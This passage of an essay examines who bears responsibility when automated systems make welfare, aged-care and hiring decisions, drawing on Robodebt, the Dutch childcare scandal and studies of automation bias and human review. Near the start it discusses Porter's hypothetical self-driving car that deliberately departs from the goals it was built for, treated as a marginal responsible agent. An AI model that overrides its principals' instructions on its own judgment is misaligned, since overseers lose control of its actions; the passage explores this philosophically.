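The arguments so far don't rule out responsible machines. Porter, who traces responsibility to whoever delegates, concedes that humans alone bear it only because of what today's machines are like. She imagines self-driving cars that learn to change their plans to help fallen pedestrians, even when this interferes somewhat with the goals they were built to pursue. She answers the objection that those goals aren't really the cars' own by arguing that if an employer sets her a target of 100 widgets a day, it still becomes her goal. Such a car would be a marginal case of a responsible agent if it also had enough control over its actions and understood them well enough. Gratitude or resentment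 towards it might make sense, and so might retraining, but a punishment that relies on suffering wouldn't.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, raises the question of whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. List says that people remain responsible if they knowingly operate a system, authorise its use or design it, and he doubts that unpredictability alone excuses them. His comparison with parents might suggest that a designer's responsibility can end, since we don't normally hold parents responsible for what their adult children do. But parents don't usually appoint their children to make decisions that affect strangers, such as whether they can pay their rent.

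Porter discusses a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant on a landlord's instructions, knowing that the tenant will be homeless. The philosopher Frances Kamm held that the landlord bears all the responsibility for the consequences. Porter, drawing on Jeff McMahan, thinks the lawyer is responsible too, because she could have refused. Blaming the lawyer as well doesn't excuse the landlord, whose own actions are the same either way. Similarly, a car that deliberately departed from its instructions would share responsibility with the people who delegated to it.

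A share for the machine therefore reduces the delegator's share only when there is a fixed amount to divide, as with compensation. If a recipient has lost €3,000 and the model's insurance pays €2,000, the office owes her at most another €1,000, but it still owes her a full explanation.

Blame can also shrink, but for a different reason. A manager who hires a caseworker with excellent references is less to blame if he secretly falsifies files, because she had no reasonable way of knowing. If she had seen the falsified files and kept him on, his guilt wouldn't reduce hers.

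## Could the delegator have known? Evidence from real deployments

Whether a manager had a reasonable way of knowing is partly a question of fact, and people who deploy automated systems often say they had none. The hypothetical welfare office could have predicted that its model would flag thousands of honest people, though not which ones.

### What the office could have calculated

How far the office can trust a flag depends on how common fraud is, as well as on the model. Only about 14% of the welfare model's flags are right (800 out of 5,750), although it is wrong about just one honest person in twenty, because there are 99 honest recipients for every fraudster. Statisticians call the share of fraudsters in the whole group the base rate. The same model, which flags 80% of fraudsters and 5% of everyone else, gives very different results when the base rate changes:

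| Recipients committing fraud | Fraudsters flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 4,975 | 7% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |

A developer who tested the model on a set of old files, half of them fraudulent, could truthfully report that 94% of its flags were right. The manager would then have to notice that fraud is rarer among her recipients than in the test files, so a smaller share of the flags would be right.

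The office's old files are a poor guide to the real rates, since inspectors chose whom to investigate. The office could instead pick 2,000 recipients at random before the launch, investigate all of them while their payments continued, and compare the results with the model's scores. It would find about 20 fraudsters and 1,980 honest people, and the model would flag about 99 of the honest people. Allowing for luck in the sample, the office could then be fairly confident that the model flags between 4% and 6% of all honest recipients, or roughly 4,000 to 5,900 people. It would know much less about how many fraudsters the model catches, because it would be judging from only about 20 cases. But even if the model caught all 1,000 fraudsters and wrongly flagged only 4,000 people, four flags in five would still be false.

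The number of false flags also becomes more predictable as the number of recipients grows. If each honest recipient independently has a one-in-twenty risk of being falsely flagged, there is a 95% chance that the total will be within about 140 of 4,950. An office that used the model on only ten honest people would have a 60% chance of no false flags, and could be surprised by one. So the more decisions an office delegates, the weaker its excuse that it didn't expect errors.

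If the model learns every night, these figures go out of date and the office has to keep drawing new samples, which costs money. An office that doesn't do this has chosen to save the money, and its ignorance in the autumn results from that choice.

### Robodebt

Some real delegators have had far more evidence than an error rate. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, involved no learning. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), describes how it worked. The government used tax records to find a benefit recipient's income, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with the income she had reported. If the two differed, she had to explain why. If she didn't provide enough information, the government declared that she owed it money. It could then deduct the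 debt from her later benefits, or take it from her tax refund or bank account.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the rest, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden that amount in every fortnight she claimed benefits. Anyone can find this error with simple arithmetic. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved a first settlement in 2021, said it should have been "obvious" to the government that many recipients don't have a stable income, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021).

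The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money. For one group of claimants, a later calculation without averaging produced a debt at least as large as the amount the government had recovered, so the scheme has no simple error rate. But the government has admitted that it had no proper legal basis for any debt based on averaging alone.

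It had received warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to consider what a person actually earned or received each fortnight. In February 2015, a minute to two ministers said the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal intended for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary and didn't mention averaging. A Royal Commission's 2023 report, which Beach quotes at length, found that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, had signed the minute but "chose not to inquire" why the later document contradicted it.

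Other members of the Cabinet may have a better excuse, because the Commission thought that nobody could have learned from the proposal alone that it involved averaging. But these members were ignorant only because others in the same government had left this out, so the government as a whole can hardly use their ignorance as a defence.

More warnings followed. Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, and the Commission concluded that by the beginning of 2017 the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent. Its report also criticises Alan Tudge, who became human services minister in 2016, for using the media in a way that discouraged criticism and prevented open discussion of the scheme's flaws. Complaints are probably the easiest way for a public body to learn about its errors, so a minister who discourages them has a weak excuse if he later says he didn't know.

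In 2021, Murphy wasn't convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He thought that one should usually suspect a blunder before a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Based on these, the claimants added a claim of misfeasance in public office concerning five senior officials. Misfeasance requires that an official acted unlawfully and knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness and the likely harm. The parties settled, so the claim was never tried. Beach expected that a trial would have been mostly about the officials' states of mind, but said it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the government liable for what they did.

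The change between 2021 and 2026 should make us careful about any delegator who says nobody knew. In 2021, the court hadn't seen most of the evidence about what officials had read in 2015.

Under the new settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million to run the payment scheme. This is in addition to the A$112 million from 2021. Many claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. People who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 claimants have registered and that the whole affair has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.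 The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

One government introduced the Robodebt scheme, and a later one agreed to pay the settlement. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" and blamed the previous government. A recipient who wanted to hear from the people who had made the decision would have learned more from the Royal Commission's hearings than from the settlement.

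### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes the model as a self-learning algorithm whose use became public in 2019, and reports that the authorities penalised families on a mere suspicion of fraud. One mother, Chermaine Leysner, got a letter in 2012 telling her to repay childcare allowance dating back to 2008. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and other carers, most of them from low-income families. People from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately.

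*Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (DutchNews.nl, 2021) reports Amnesty's finding that the Dutch tax authority's model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as an input, and that people without Dutch citizenship got higher risk scores as a result. Even if the training procedure chose how much weight citizenship would get, a person had to decide that the model could use it. This weakens the defence that the model found its own criteria and that officials couldn't have foreseen them. People also decided what would happen to a family with a high score, and the authorities chose to treat suspicion as sufficient.

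Officials have a better excuse when a learning system discriminates indirectly. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that a seemingly neutral feature, such as a postal code, can correlate with nationality or ethnicity. Even if the tax authority had deleted the citizenship field, the system could still have given foreigners higher scores, and an official who looked only at the list of inputs might have missed it.

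She could have found it by looking at the outputs, though. In Rotterdam, the city used machine learning to score welfare recipients for risk. After records requests and months of negotiation, the journalists of Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and designed an experiment that showed how it systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups. They write that for people the system flagged, small errors led to cuts in benefits, large repayment demands and in some cases the loss of all benefits. They also say that agencies don't necessarily understand the systems they use. This may well be true, but a few outsiders could remedy that lack of understanding, so it is different from the kind Matthias had in mind. The city could have run similar tests without negotiating for access.

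The childcare scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021. That was a severe political penalty, but the resignation alone doesn't explain to Leysner why she got her letter. Other agencies didn't learn much from it either. *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reports that the Dutch data protection authority, in its annual report for 2023, said "very little has changed" since a parliamentary inquiry into the scandal and that government agencies were still widely using ill-considered algorithms that discriminate. No Dutch official can now say that she has never heard of a risk model discriminating, though perhaps one could have in 2012.

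### Aged care in Australia

Since November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much government support many older Australians get in their own homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and the algorithm assigns a funding level. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three layers in the algorithm. The law sets out the first two, but the third consists of regression equations, formulas whose weights normally come from fitting them to past data. So part of the algorithm seems to be learned, if only by a simple, old method, although the national auditor's report, ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, calls the algorithm rules-based. The learned part stays fixed until the department changes it.

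At a Senate inquiry in August 2026, the aged care researcher Kathy Eagar described two people with otherwise identical needs whose functional scores differed by one point. One would get about A$41,000 and the other A$80,000 (Weisenberger, 2026, *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*). Eagar also said that only about a fifth of the tool's 622 questions affect the result.

The department had collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial in 2023 and asked a consultancy, Taylor Fry, whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. The consultants mainly considered a system operating alongside human funding assessments. They thought it prudent to run any such system for a while without letting it affect funding, and said their review did not cover whether it could replace a human decision-maker. They also noticed that fewer than 3% of participants had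 completed the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria. Assessors had seldom used the tests for cognition in the first half of the trial.

In October 2025, the department prepared to tell assessment organisations that their assessors must accept the algorithm's result for ongoing home support. Assessors could still override it to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes. The department's reason was that the new legal rules prescribed the criteria for each funding level and did not allow assessors to choose a different level. Officials expected somebody to ask how they knew the algorithm would be right if assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement. Their draft answer was that the algorithm was built on more than 22,000 assessments and that the department would monitor it.

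According to the Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing later established that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction. The department cites the 22,000 trial assessments and another 200,000 from 2024–25. Both may be accurate, because the trial tested the questions and supplied data for the algorithm, which isn't the same as checking whether the finished algorithm gives people the right funding. In October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, similarly noted that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports.

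Nobody has established how often the algorithm is wrong, and the Ombudsman didn't test this. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the tool combines 11 separate assessment instruments, each with its own error rate, and that no studies show how well the combined result predicts the services people need. The nearest substitute is the number of requests for the department to review a decision. The Aged Care Guide reports 989 requests under the new system, compared with 170 in the last full financial year of the old one.

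The share of those reviews that changed the decision depends on which requests are counted. Weisenberger reports 13% of completed reviews, apparently based on an earlier count. According to the Aged Care Guide, the department had finalised 606 requests by early June. It changed the decision in 132 of them (22%) and upheld it in 92. People had withdrawn another 215, and 102 had no legal standing. (These outcomes add up to 541, so 65 are unaccounted for.) Of the 224 cases where the department clearly decided one way or the other, it changed the decision in 59%. None of these percentages is the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review already think something is wrong, while others with equally bad results may be too ill or confused to ask.

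A better measurement wouldn't have been difficult. The department could have asked pairs of experienced assessors to judge a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result, then compared their judgments with the algorithm's. It would have needed pairs because assessors also disagree with one another. While assessors were free to override the algorithm, their overrides provided a rough record of where they thought it was wrong. The department lost most of that record when it restricted overrides.

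The government had serious reasons for wanting a uniform method. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the old process wasn't fit for purpose and that some people had waited ten months just for an assessment. He has also said the old system misallocated A$4 billion, which Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* concedes may well be true. A new system could be wrong about many people and still be an improvement, but the department could know that only by measuring its errors. It would be in a much stronger position today if it had done so.

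When people dispute the results, the department stresses that the algorithm relies on what assessors enter. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* quotes a critic, Dr Ryan, who says an assessor can enter everything correctly and still get an entirely wrong result. Porter would presumably say that the department can't pass responsibility to assessors this way, since it decided that they must accept the outcome.

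The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and hadn't complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to give people a way to seek review, explanations in plain language, and access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. The department had therefore been told what to watch for more than two years before the algorithm took over.

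He said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both statements can be true, because the department could read the equations but the public couldn't. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, shortly before the Ombudsman's report, though it isn't yet clear whether outsiders can use it to reproduce people's results. The opacity here came mostly from the department's decision about what to publish, whereas with a neural network it may limit what anyone can know.

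Other official bodies have reached similar conclusions. In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) recommended letting clinical assessors override inappropriate results by the end of 2026. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that a Senate committee called in November for immediate changes to the law to allow this, and adds that an override wouldn't fix the scoring. The government plans a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027 and an independent report on the algorithm in the first half of that year. People who get too little support have so far been offered reviews, which they must request within 28 days of receiving the decision, but not a compensation scheme like the one offered to Robodebt's victims.

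### Ignorance that someone could have avoided

None of these cases looks like a true responsibility gap. In Robodebt, officials had the crucial information before the launch, and at least one minister had good reason to ask about it and didn't. The Dutch tax authority could have known about the citizenship field by reading its own list of inputs. Rotterdam could also have known, though it would have had to do some statistical work. The aged care department is harder to judge because we don't yet know how much harm its algorithm has done, but the department did remove a check before measuring what the check was preventing.

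Whether a system learned from data is a poor guide to how much its owners could have known. Robodebt did not learn from data, and it did enormous harm for more than four years. Fairly ordinary factors mattered more, such as whether anyone read the legal advice, tested the results on real people, or listened to complaints.

A true gap would require a harm that competent testing couldn't reveal, and a delegator who had tested the system and kept monitoring it. That is easier to imagine with Porter's lifting robot than with a benefits model. A system that sorts people can go wrong in only a few ways, because it either flags someone or doesn't, or assigns her one of a few funding levels. An office can list all of these mistakes before the launch and decide what should happen after each. A robot or an AI agent can act in too many ways for anyone to list its possible mistakes, and some may cause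 a kind of harm no one thought of. Matthias's argument is strongest for these systems. Still, whoever releases an agent can foresee that it will sometimes do something unforeseen, and can limit which files, accounts and people it can reach. If she gave it access to everything for convenience, her failure to foresee the particular harm is less of an excuse.

One objection is that these warnings are obvious only in hindsight. After a disaster, investigators search thousands of documents and find the one that predicted it, although it may not have stood out at the time. The objection is weak for Robodebt, because the warning concerned the scheme's central feature and reached the responsible minister. It is stronger in the aged care case, because consultants' reports contain many caveats. An official could reasonably have read Taylor Fry's remark about a trial period as just another caveat, at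 least until she was about to abolish the override.

Scandals are also an unreliable basis for general conclusions. A case usually becomes a scandal because someone can show that the authorities ignored a warning. If a system harms people in a way nobody could have foreseen, there is no ignored warning to find, and the case may never get a Royal Commission. We should therefore expect a list of famous failures to contain few true gaps, even if such gaps are common. The list also leaves out systems that work well, so we can't use it to judge how often automated decisions go wrong or whether the caseworkers these systems replaced did better.

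All four systems also belonged to public bodies, in countries with parliamentary inquiries, independent watchdogs and laws that let outsiders request documents. Even there, the public didn't learn in detail what officials had known until about eight years after the first legal advice on averaging. If a private company's lawyers had given it a similar warning about its hiring software in 2014, we probably still wouldn't know about it.

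## Does a human reviewer make someone responsible?

An office that expects its model to make mistakes can have an employee approve each decision before it takes effect. This is probably the most common answer to the problem of responsibility, and it seems to need no new theory, because a person who makes the final decision is responsible for it.

The philosopher Eva Schmidt sets out the proposal in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn’t me!*, using the example of a biased hiring system much like the one that misled the personnel manager Herbert. If the system works alone, there may be nobody to blame, but if it only advises a recruiter, the recruiter decides and is responsible. Like Baum, Mantel and colleagues, Schmidt adds the condition that the recruiter must see the reasons for the advice.

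The proposal is much less attractive if reviewers rarely catch the machine's mistakes. One cause of missed mistakes is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer with this bias may approve a wrong decision, or may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

### Confident and wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote code. Each participant had to deliver six short Python functions. The agent got two right, made mistakes in two that visibly failed an automatic check, and made mistakes in the other two that passed it. The instructions had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

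One of these silent defects was in a program that added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Running the example that came with the task did not expose it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the compulsory check, but often the extra work couldn't have revealed the defect, as when they asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases they produced evidence that exposed the mistake but misread it. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence in their work four or five out of five.

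A reviewer's sincere belief that she checked a decision properly is therefore weak evidence that she did. The time she spent may be better evidence. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed one, though some of the difference may be time spent repairing the code. Skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

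Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, people stay alert to mistakes only while they keep seeing them. About six in seven of the flags handled by the reviewer at the hypothetical welfare office are false, but a false flag is harder to see than a failed check. Unless somebody investigates the cases afterwards and tells her the results, she can approve hundreds of false flags without seeing a mistake, so their frequency may not keep her alert.

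The tasks were short and the stakes were low, as some participants pointed out, and the success rate for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%. Reviewers elsewhere may therefore catch more or less than 39% of errors. Still, the participants had the authority to change anything, and the researchers conclude that giving a user final approval isn't enough to make her meaningfully responsible.

### Biased advice and biased reviewers

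A much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which published its full report in 2025, tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose which one to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed.

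About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals about this bias and warned them that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much an applicant's gender and nationality had counted in the model's advice.

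The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often, but not very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Yet the advice changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair model this bias disappeared, and with the generic model it became a bias against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues call the professionals' behaviour algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because they often overrode the advice, partly to suit their own preferences. Reviewers who often override advice can therefore lose the benefit of good advice and still be influenced by bad advice.

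This complicates Schmidt's version of the proposal. The professionals could see that gender had counted in the recommendation, so they met her condition and we may hold them responsible for following it. But the women they turned down were no better off than if a machine had decided alone. Adding a reviewer can give us someone to blame without protecting anybody, and an office that adds one should be clear about whether it is trying to assign responsibility or protect people.

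Their employers would also deserve some of the blame. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, the professionals saw themselves as representing their company and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the system's, had been right.

### How often do people defer?

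The answer varies widely between experiments. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with an AI system's rating attached, and deliberately made 12 of the ratings wrong. The wrong ratings cut the share of cases that inexperienced radiologists judged correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise helped but fell far short of preventing the errors.

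*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), by contrast, compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of only 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The tasks differed in many ways, so we can't be certain why the rates were lower. One plausible reason is that participants in the military study identified an object before they saw the system's advice, while the radiologists had the system's answer in front of them. The researchers also counted automation bias only when someone switched to a wrong answer. A welfare office could copy the military study's procedure by hiding the fraud score until the reviewer has read the file and written down her own view.

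Earlier experiments suggest that people don't defer to advice just because it comes from a machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they tended to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, similarly found that Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own professional judgment.

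If this is right, a reviewer will mostly catch the mistakes she wouldn't have made herself. For example, if the welfare model reflects the inspectors' distrust of one district, a reviewer who shares that distrust is unlikely to notice.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that called for human oversight. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, others insist on human discretion, and the strictest demand "meaningful" oversight. Green concluded that the evidence supported none of these approaches. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. When American judges departed from risk scores, they frequently did so to detain people whom the system had recommended for release, and they were often harsher when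 the defendant was Black.

There is evidence on the other side, some of which Green mentions. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. When the score was wrong, they usually overrode it. They also reduced racial disparities compared with what the score alone would have produced, apparently because they considered other things they knew about the family. This exception is important because the staff were handling real cases, whereas most of the discouraging results come from experiments. It also suggests that a useful reviewer needs some information the machine doesn't have.

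### Measuring a reviewer's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to decisions she makes with a machine. They start from entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. If Z is the final decision and Y is everything the machine contributes, the person's share is

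H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

The denominator is the total uncertainty about the decision, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the machine recommended. The person's share is zero if the recommendation lets us predict every decision perfectly, and one if it doesn't help us predict them at all.

Suppose a system recommends stopping a payment in half of all cases and continuing it in the other half, and a reviewer follows 95% of each kind of recommendation. Her decisions also divide evenly, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Once we know the recommendation, there is only a 5% chance that she decided otherwise, and the remaining uncertainty is

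−0.05 × log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits.

Her share is therefore about 0.29. If she follows 99% of the recommendations, it drops to about 0.08. Her share differs from the proportion of decisions she changes, which is 5% in the first case and 1% in the second.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a hypothetical weapon that identifies targets and leaves the final decision to a human operator. They assumed an ideal operator who knows how reliable the machine is and uses all the information available. Her share of responsibility still falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and it is close to zero when the machine is three times as good. It is rational for her to follow a machine that is more accurate than she is, so the right to overrule it makes little difference. Her share rises if she and the machine's designers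 weigh the possible mistakes very differently, because she then has a reason to ignore good advice.

The measure covers only causal responsibility and doesn't account for whether the reviewer's disagreements are sensible. A reviewer who ignores the files and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, because we can't predict her decision from the recommendation, while one who always does the opposite of the recommendation gets zero because she is perfectly predictable. The measure also assumes that the people and the machine behave consistently, so an office whose model changes every night would have to keep recalculating it.

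A high share isn't desirable in itself, since it means the machine has little influence. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a case that Green discusses, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score that never changes a decision is useless. The measure works better as a warning. When a reviewer's share is close to zero, an office shouldn't present her as the person who decides.

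### The welfare office's reviewer

Suppose the welfare office's reviewer recognises 20% of the 4,950 false flags and upholds every correct one. She saves 990 honest people from losing their payments, but 3,960 still lose theirs, along with 800 fraudsters. Her review reduces the share of honest people among those losing payments from 86% to 83%.

On Douer and Meyer's measure, her share of responsibility is about 0.14, if we count all 100,000 recipients and assume that she sees only the flagged ones. She would get the same score by overriding 990 flags at random. Random overrides would free roughly 852 honest people and 138 fraudsters, so her review of the files helped about 138 more honest people than chance would have. This result reflects the model as much as her, because when most flags are false, almost any way of cancelling them does some good.

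The reviewer's job is to check flags, so it is fair to ask her why she let a particular flag stand. Blame depends on what she knew and could do. If nobody told her how often the model is wrong, she may reasonably have assumed that most flags were right. If she did know, she had a good reason to override any flag she couldn't confirm.

The case for blaming her is weaker than it sounds, because with two minutes for each file she could confirm very few flags and would have to override nearly all of them, including most of the correct ones. Her manager would probably notice within a week and tell her to stop. She would then know that she had the power to override flags only as long as she rarely used it. The most we could fairly expect of her is to report that she can't do the job properly. If the manager ignores the report, he or she can no longer claim not to have known about the problem.

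### The nearest human

When something goes wrong, a human reviewer may be blamed even though she had limited control over what the automated system did. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a person in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest to the accident absorbs the blame, and this protects the system. According to a summary of Elish's work by the ethnography organisation EPIC, this can happen by accident or by design.

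In his Observer column *Moral crumple zones*, John Naughton applied the idea to the safety driver whom prosecutors charged over the 2018 Uber test-car death in Arizona. The driver's job was to watch a car that mostly drove itself and take over if it made a mistake. People are bad at this kind of supervision. Baum and colleagues note that attention drifts over time and people get used to signs that something is wrong. A company that relies on one person's unbroken attention for hours at a time should expect it to lapse eventually.

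The driver had some control and may deserve a good deal of the blame. Elish's idea is useful because it draws attention to how everyone else treats the matter as closed once the driver has been blamed.

One way to tell whether a person is serving as a crumple zone is to imagine someone else in her place. If most people in the driver's seat would eventually have looked away, replacing the driver wouldn't have made the road much safer, and the main fault lies with whoever designed the job. The same test can count against a reviewer. If her colleagues at the welfare office catch 60% of the false flags given the same files and the same amount of time, and she catches 20%, she can't blame the arrangement for the difference.

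Green describes a clearer example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief said the technology hadn't failed and blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The companies behind the system also blamed its users. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but their superiors had chosen to give them a tool that would produce about 24 false matches for every correct one, and had to rely on them to catch every false one.

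Green sees this as a general danger of requiring human oversight. An agency can advertise a system as more accurate than its staff, then point to the staff as the safeguard when critics say the system makes mistakes. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity of an algorithm that influences what help job seekers get, but described it as only a "second opinion" when people objected.

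### When review does ground responsibility

A reviewer can still be responsible for a decision. A caseworker who reads a file properly and stops a payment on bad evidence is to blame, even if a computer suggested stopping it. To be responsible in the same way, a reviewer needs time, information, authority and a reason to use them.

At two minutes each, reviewing the welfare office's 5,750 flags takes 192 hours, or about five weeks of one person's work. At half an hour each, it takes 2,875 hours, which is less than two full-time employees work in a year. That seems a modest amount of time for checking whether thousands of people should lose their income. More time may not be enough, though. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, notes that earlier studies disagree about the effect of time pressure, which may depend on the task.

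What happens when the reviewer runs out of time also matters. In Douer and Meyer's model, an operator who must approve each action has the same share of responsibility as one who can only veto it, but the model leaves out time. At the welfare office, payments stop after a week unless the reviewer objects, so recipients whose files she doesn't reach lose their payments. If payments continued until she approved the stop, her backlog would cost the office money instead of leaving recipients unable to pay their rent. She would also have to act before anyone was harmed, which makes it more natural to call the decision hers.

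The information the reviewer needs includes the share of flags that are false and facts the model didn't use, such as the recipient's own account. Explanations of the model's output are less certain to help. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and an article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor advice even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. But *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a better result for parole decisions, using explanations that deal specifically with fairness. Perhaps explanations work better when they help the reviewer look for a particular kind of mistake.

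Feedback looks more promising. In the coding experiment, participants saw how their first three programs had performed before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of the improvement. The welfare office could easily try the same thing by investigating a random sample of the flags its reviewers let stand and telling the reviewers what it found.

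A reviewer's authority has to include more than the right to click "override". Douer and Meyer mention the "double bind" of an operator who has a duty but not the power to fulfil it. A reviewer who notices that flags cluster in one district can correct them one at a time for years without fixing the cause. To fix it, she needs to be able to get the model suspended or the cut-off changed, or at least to reach someone who can do so and has to reply.

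Reviewers often have an incentive to approve what the system suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, which makes it easier to agree with the machine. If the office wants reasons in writing, it should also ask for them when a reviewer lets a flag stand. Rewarding good results in general is not enough either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most professionals would have earned more by following the discriminatory model every time, so their pay gave them a reason to discriminate.

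A reviewer who has all of this can fairly answer for the decisions she approves, and take the blame if she was careless. The manager remains responsible too. If the conditions are missing, the manager is also responsible for their absence, and shouldn't tell recipients that a person decided their case.

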